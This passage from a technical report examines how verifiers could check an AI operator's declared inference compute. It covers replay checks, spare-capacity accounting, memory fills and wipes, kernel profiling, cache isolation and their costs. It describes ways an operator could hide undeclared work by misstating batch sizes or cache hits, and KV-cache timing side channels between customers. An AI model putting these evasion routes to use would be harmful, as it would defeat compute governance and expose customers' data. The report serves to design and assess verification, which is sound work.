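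Anchuri and colleagues propose a method that needs much less computation and takes milliseconds. The operator commits to all the activations, and the verifier checks a few of them along a random path from the output back to the input. This check can reveal that the operator used a model with clearly different behaviour, but it doesn't prove that every step was correct. The method also discloses some of the weights and activations.

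### Accounting for spare capacity

All these checks test whether a recorded output came from the declared model. A verifier may also want to know whether the GPUs did any other work. Hidden work leaves no record to sample, so the verifier has to show that the declared work left the GPUs no spare capacity for it.

Cankaya and colleagues argue that many successful checks make hidden work unlikely, because the cluster would not have had enough time and free capacity for it. That holds only if the declared work kept the cluster busy. They also call for separate throughput accounting, and note that the tap stops an operator from taking the results of hidden work out of the cluster, but not from doing the work. Cankaya's overview suggests simulating how much memory, bandwidth and arithmetic the declared work should use, then comparing this with the number of tokens produced. The overview refers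 to work in progress but doesn't give a finished method.

The running example shows why such an account must cover more than time. Suppose the operator declares 41 requests in flight, and the decode steps fill the whole hour. At the ideal limits, each step takes 17.5 milliseconds but needs only 2.9 milliseconds of arithmetic. The engine could therefore add about 200 prompt tokens to every step without slowing it down, much as chunked prefill does. That would be nearly 12,000 hidden tokens per second, compared with 2,300 declared ones. A full batch of 171 requests leaves a similar amount of arithmetic capacity idle in each step, but almost no memory for the hidden requests' KV cache.

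Batch sizes make the account easier to falsify. An operator who runs 171 requests at a time but declares 41 could produce a million tokens in about 2.6 minutes and claim it took 7.2, leaving 4.6 minutes for hidden work. Cankaya's exact replay can help detect this, because rerunning the work with the wrong batch size usually produces different rounding errors. Extra requests in a declared batch could be detected the same way.

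This defence has gaps. In Cankaya's tests, batch size no longer affected the results of prefill once texts exceeded about 4,000 tokens. In decode, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results. Batch-invariant kernels make answers easy to check, but they remove this evidence altogether, which makes hidden requests harder to find. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose rounding depends on batch size. Even then, a separate hidden program that ran between the declared steps would leave their rounding unchanged, and the verifier could detect it only from the lost time.

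Prefix caching adds more uncertainty. Suppose an operator declares that it computed a 10,000-token prompt in full, when 9,000 tokens came from the cache. The false declaration would hide about 1,375 teraFLOP of spare capacity, or 0.7 seconds of both GPUs' time at peak speed. Running the request again would normally give the same answer whether or not the operator used the cache, though the rounding might differ if the attention kernel treats cached tokens separately.

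The recorded traffic shows whether an earlier request began with the same text, but not whether its KV cache was still in memory. That depends on how long the operator keeps the caches of idle sessions, a choice that could change the amount of computed input about tenfold in the coding-agent logs. If the verifier assumes that the engine reused everything it could, an honest operator with a small cache will appear to have a lot of unexplained capacity. Assuming that the engine computed everything would let a dishonest operator use the compute saved by cache hits for undeclared work. A log of cache hits would narrow the range of possible compute use, but the verifier would need a way to check the log.

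Even an accurate account would usually show some spare capacity, because demand changes during the day. DeepSeek moves some of its servers to research and training at night. A verifier could ask to replay the training too, but some common training kernels add numbers in an unpredictable order, and Cankaya's tests covered only inference. Servers that the operator declares idle have no work to replay, so the verifier would need another safeguard, such as filling their memory with random data.

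## What other forms of monitoring cost a serving engine

Filling an idle server's memory with random data puts little burden on the operator, because the server has no requests to process. On a busy server, the data takes space from the KV cache. Among other safeguards, repeatable kernels use extra computing time, bandwidth caps reduce flexibility, and detailed profiling and limits on cache sharing make customers wait longer.

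### Filling GPU memory

In a memory challenge, the verifier makes a machine store data that can't be compressed, then requests random pieces of it within a short time limit. A machine that always returns the right pieces must hold nearly all the data, so it can't be using that space for an undeclared model.

Suppose the verifier fills 20% of the two H200s' memory, or 56 GB, and the engine still leaves 10% free for intermediate results. The weights still take up 141 GB, so the whole 56 GB comes out of the KV cache.

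| Verifier's share of GPU memory | Space for KV cache | Requests of 2,000 tokens | Ideal decode rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 113 GB | 171 | 6,500 tokens/s |
| 10% | 84 GB | 128 | 5,500 tokens/s |
| 20% | 56 GB | 85 | 4,100 tokens/s |
| 30% | 28 GB | 42 | 2,400 tokens/s |

At 20%, the number of requests halves, but throughput falls by only 36% because each step reads less cache. An 8-bit cache would bring the number of requests back to 171, but the same cache would allow about 340 without the fill.

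The fill also leaves more of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity idle. With 85 requests in flight, MFU falls from 46% to 30%. The measure therefore works best against hidden jobs that need a lot of memory, such as training or running a second large model. It does less to stop extra prompts for the model already loaded.

The verifier can fill less memory with random data if it counts the memory that declared work needs. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online research note, calls this proof of memory and suggests that declared work should account for more than 95% of the total. In the running example, the weights and a full batch use 253 of 282 GB, so 15 GB of random data would bring the total to 95%. With only 41 requests in flight, the verifier would have to fill about 100 GB, and the engine would have to wait for some of that space whenever demand rose.

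A server could also cheat by fetching the data from another server. Cankaya estimates that a read from local memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds and a fetch from another server takes one to two microseconds, but knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish them. The verifier might need a probe at every server, which would be expensive, or might have to disconnect the servers during the challenge.

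### Wiping a whole machine

A wipe uses the same technique on all of a machine's memory and disks at once. It is meant to complement a bandwidth cap, which slows the transfer of model updates but doesn't prevent a machine from accumulating them.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes the engineering company's first experiments. Sending enough random data to fill a rack would take two to three hours over a 400 Gb/s link, so the machine generates the data from a short seed instead. Each stored value is a hash that depends on earlier hashes, so a cheater who discards one must calculate at least 65,536 hashes to recreate it. In the tests, the host processor could calculate only about 40,900 in one millisecond, the assumed round trip to the verifier, so the cheater's reply would arrive too late.

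This protection makes filling the memory slow. In one configuration, the machine had to calculate about 2,000 hashes for every one it kept, and filling 130 GiB would have taken 61 hours. Splitting the memory into sections and filling them in parallel was much faster. From these tests, Amodo Design estimates that filling the GPU and host memory of a compute tray, one of the servers in a rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, would take 43 minutes.

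Disks take far longer to fill. A 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB/s slowed down after about 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB/s, so filling it took about 95 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would need more than 24 hours. Writing to several drives in parallel or moving the disks out of the servers might shorten this. The 24-hour and 43-minute figures are extrapolations. The complete procedure ran only on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, where it overwrote an attached disk and more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory.

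The amount of memory that a wipe misses is also uncertain. Amodo Design expects less than 1 GiB, mainly for the operating system and drivers. That figure seems to leave out spare flash memory inside the disks, which the host can't normally address but an operator might reach by changing the firmware. One online commentary on the test estimates that a full rack has more than 100 TB of this spare flash. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a wipe has to cover more than 99.99% of a rack's memory to rule out a hidden model of 1 GB, so the spare flash could leave room for one.

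The time lost to wiping depends on how often it happens, which depends on the bandwidth cap. The same note considers an operator who secretly sends new 3 GB models to inference servers. At 100 KB/s, one transfer takes 8.3 hours. If the verifier wiped the server each time such a transfer could have finished, and each wipe took 43 minutes, the server would lose about 8% of its time. Under a 1 MB/s cap, the transfer takes 50 minutes, and wiping would take up almost half the time. The note calls for wipes every few minutes, which would also stop much smaller models, but Amodo Design's method cannot wipe a server nearly that often.

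After each wipe, the operator has to reload the model through a fast channel reserved for declared weights, but the stored prefixes are lost. In the coding-agent logs, the median call had about 119,000 cached tokens. Recomputing them with Llama-3.1-70B takes about 35,000 teraFLOP, or 18 seconds on both H200s at peak speed. If wipes came every five minutes and an agent sent a request every ten seconds, one request in 30 would have to start from scratch. At the logs' hit rate of 95.7%, the engine would then compute 7.5% of the input instead of 4.3%, which is 1.7 times as much work for the same token count.

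Wiping does make one part of the accounting easier, because an operator can't claim a cache hit for text the engine last processed before the wipe. The verifier therefore knows that the first request afterwards required a full prefill.

### Profiling individual kernels

Profiling shows in detail what a machine is doing, whereas filling and wiping memory limit what it can do. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check a model's size from a GPU's performance counters, without access to the weights or prompts. For each kernel, the counters record quantities such as the arithmetic performed and the bytes loaded, which depend on the dimensions of the model's matrices. The software then searches for a model that fits the readings but contradicts the operator's claim about size, and the claim is suspect if it finds one.

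A customer could use such a check to find out whether a cloud provider had substituted a smaller model, and a regulator could use it to enforce a maximum size. The project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes tests on an H100 and two consumer cards, with claimed sizes 25% above and below the true one. In the minimum-size tests, each model generated two tokens, one in prefill and one in decode. The maximum-size tests also included operators who split matrix operations into smaller ones to disguise a large model. Neither set-up resembles a busy serving engine, where requests constantly join and leave.

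Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE identifies families of inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy from 24 counters, but makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long. The slowdown is this large because the counters come from Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA debugging tool not designed for continuous use. If the same overhead applied to the running example, full-batch throughput would drop from 6,500 to between 120 and 500 tokens per second, and each user would receive at most three tokens per second.

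Ordinary telemetry causes no measurable slowdown, but its once-a-second readings can only help to recognise training. They don't reveal the dimensions of the model.

Sampling could make detailed profiling practical. Profiling one decode step in 10,000, about one every four and a half minutes in the running example, would take 0.1 to 0.5% more time, not counting the time to start the profiler. But the operator would probably notice the profiler and could pause hidden work until it stopped. The verifier would also need assurance that the profiled program was the one serving customers. Sampling therefore seems better suited to checking the size of a declared model than to finding undeclared work.

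### Separate caches for each customer

Limits on cache sharing protect customers from one another rather than helping a verifier, but they change how much computation each token takes. They stop one customer from using response times to test whether another has recently sent a certain prompt. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the timing difference for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100. With a 2,119-token opening, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it.

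Reconstructing free text this way is infeasible when the cache matches whole blocks, because an attacker would have to guess all the tokens in a block at once, and a 16-token block has about 10^83 possibilities. But business software often inserts a name or account number into a fixed template. An attacker who knows the template needs only one request to test whether a particular account number is in the cache. Addagada argues that larger blocks don't help against this. But they should help a little when unpredictable text follows the account number in the same block, because the attacker has to match that text too.

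The timing signal is also weaker on a busy server. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model in vLLM and measured the gap between cached and uncached response times, relative to their normal variation. The gap fell from 0.78 on a quiet server to 0.21 when two programs were sending other requests, and adding more programs made no detectable difference. An attacker would need roughly 14 times as many measurements on the busy server to reach the same confidence. Repeating a guess is difficult because the attacker's own first request puts the text into the cache. But attackers can wait for quiet periods, so high load is not a dependable defence.

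Giving each customer a separate cache removes the signal between customers but requires more computation. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference (2025)* reports that full isolation made the first token 50% slower for Qwen-235B and 118% slower for DeepSeek-R1. The paper's system, SafeKV, lets customers share only part of the cache, which cut the delays to 12% and 34%. When requests had little text in common, all the methods performed about equally well. Isolation would therefore add much less delay at a service like Alibaba Cloud's, where cache hits between different users were rare.

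In the running example, giving each customer a separate cache reduces performance most when many customers use the same long instructions. In the earlier case, where requests share 9,000 of their 10,000 prompt tokens, separate caches would cut the number of requests that fit from about 270 to 33 if each request came from a different customer. Ideal decode throughput would fall from at least 2,500 tokens per second to about 1,250, and each new customer would add a prefill of about 1,375 teraFLOP.

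Addagada suggests avoiding most of this slowdown by adding vLLM's salt where the private part begins, instead of in the first block, so that customers could still share the common instructions. For a 2,000-token common opening and 119 private tokens, Addagada estimates a time to first token of 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps 93% of the benefit of full sharing. With a 1,500-token opening, the method keeps 63%. Addagada extrapolated these figures from the A100 measurements. vLLM would need a new option for this, and someone would have to decide where private information begins.

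Salts don't protect a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and returns one when a new prompt is similar enough to an earlier one. Returning a stored answer skips inference, so an outsider who multiplied the request's tokens by FLOP per token would count computation that never took place.

One advantage of isolation is that customers can check the reported number of cached tokens against a record of their own earlier requests, since only those requests can produce a hit. The number may be lower than the record suggests if the operator has deleted some of the cache, but a hit on text the customer never sent would be a clear error.

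### Measurements that take nothing from the engine

Collecting some of the most useful evidence doesn't slow serving. A current probe or power meter sits outside the computation, and a passive network tap copies the light in a fibre without interrupting the traffic. Cankaya notes that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, already uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network. However, equipment that also alters traffic to remove hidden messages would slow the engine down on the links between GPUs, where delays matter most. Engineers are still testing whether passive taps work on the fastest links.

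Publishing token totals and cache hit rates, as DeepSeek did, takes no extra GPU time either. It can hurt the operator commercially, though, because competitors can use the figures to estimate its expenses.

An engine log can give more detail without revealing any text. In the running example, an engine with a full batch of requests, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, serves about 920,000 requests a day. Recording each request's prompt length, cached tokens, answer length and time, at four bytes per number, would take about 15 MB a day. The log would supply most of the inputs to the token formula, but not the model's design or the work spent on rejected drafts.

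An auditor can check samples of such a log against other records. In Cankaya's design, the auditor could compare the prompt and answer lengths with the recorded traffic. If customers pay less for cached input, the auditor can also check the logged cached tokens against their bills. An operator who understated cache hits to hide spare capacity would have to charge those customers full price for the unreported hits, or their bills would not match the log.

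The table compares the measures. The operator's software produces the telemetry, totals and logs, so their value depends on such checks or on protected hardware.

| Measure | What it reveals or prevents | Cost to the engine | Evidence for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling 20% of GPU memory | Prevents hidden use of that space | 36% less decode throughput | Calculated at ideal limits |
| Wiping GPU and host memory | Removes undeclared data | About 43 minutes per GB200 tray; loss of stored prefixes | Scaled up from tests on other hardware |
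| Wiping disks as well | Removes undeclared data on disk | Over 24 hours for 15 TB | Scaled up from one 1 TB drive |
| Kernel-level profiling | Reveals limits on model size and the type of inference | 13 to 54 times the running time | Reported for WAVE, not for a busy engine |
| Ordinary telemetry | Reveals overall activity and signs of training | No measurable slowdown | Measured on nine GPU models |
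| Separate caches | Prevents timing leaks between customers | First token 50 to 118% slower | Measured with two large models |
| Selective sharing (SafeKV) | Reduces timing leaks | First token 12 to 34% slower | Measured with the same two models |
| Salt after a common opening | Prevents leaks from the private part | 7 to 37% of the caching benefit | Estimated from one model on an A100 |
| Passive meters and taps | Reveal power use, timing and traffic | No GPU time | Follows from their position outside the engine |
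| Published token totals and hit rates | Reveal how many tokens the engine computed | No extra GPU time | DeepSeek's publication; counters already in vLLM |
| Log of each request | Reveals cached and computed tokens per request | About 15 MB a day | Calculated for the running example |
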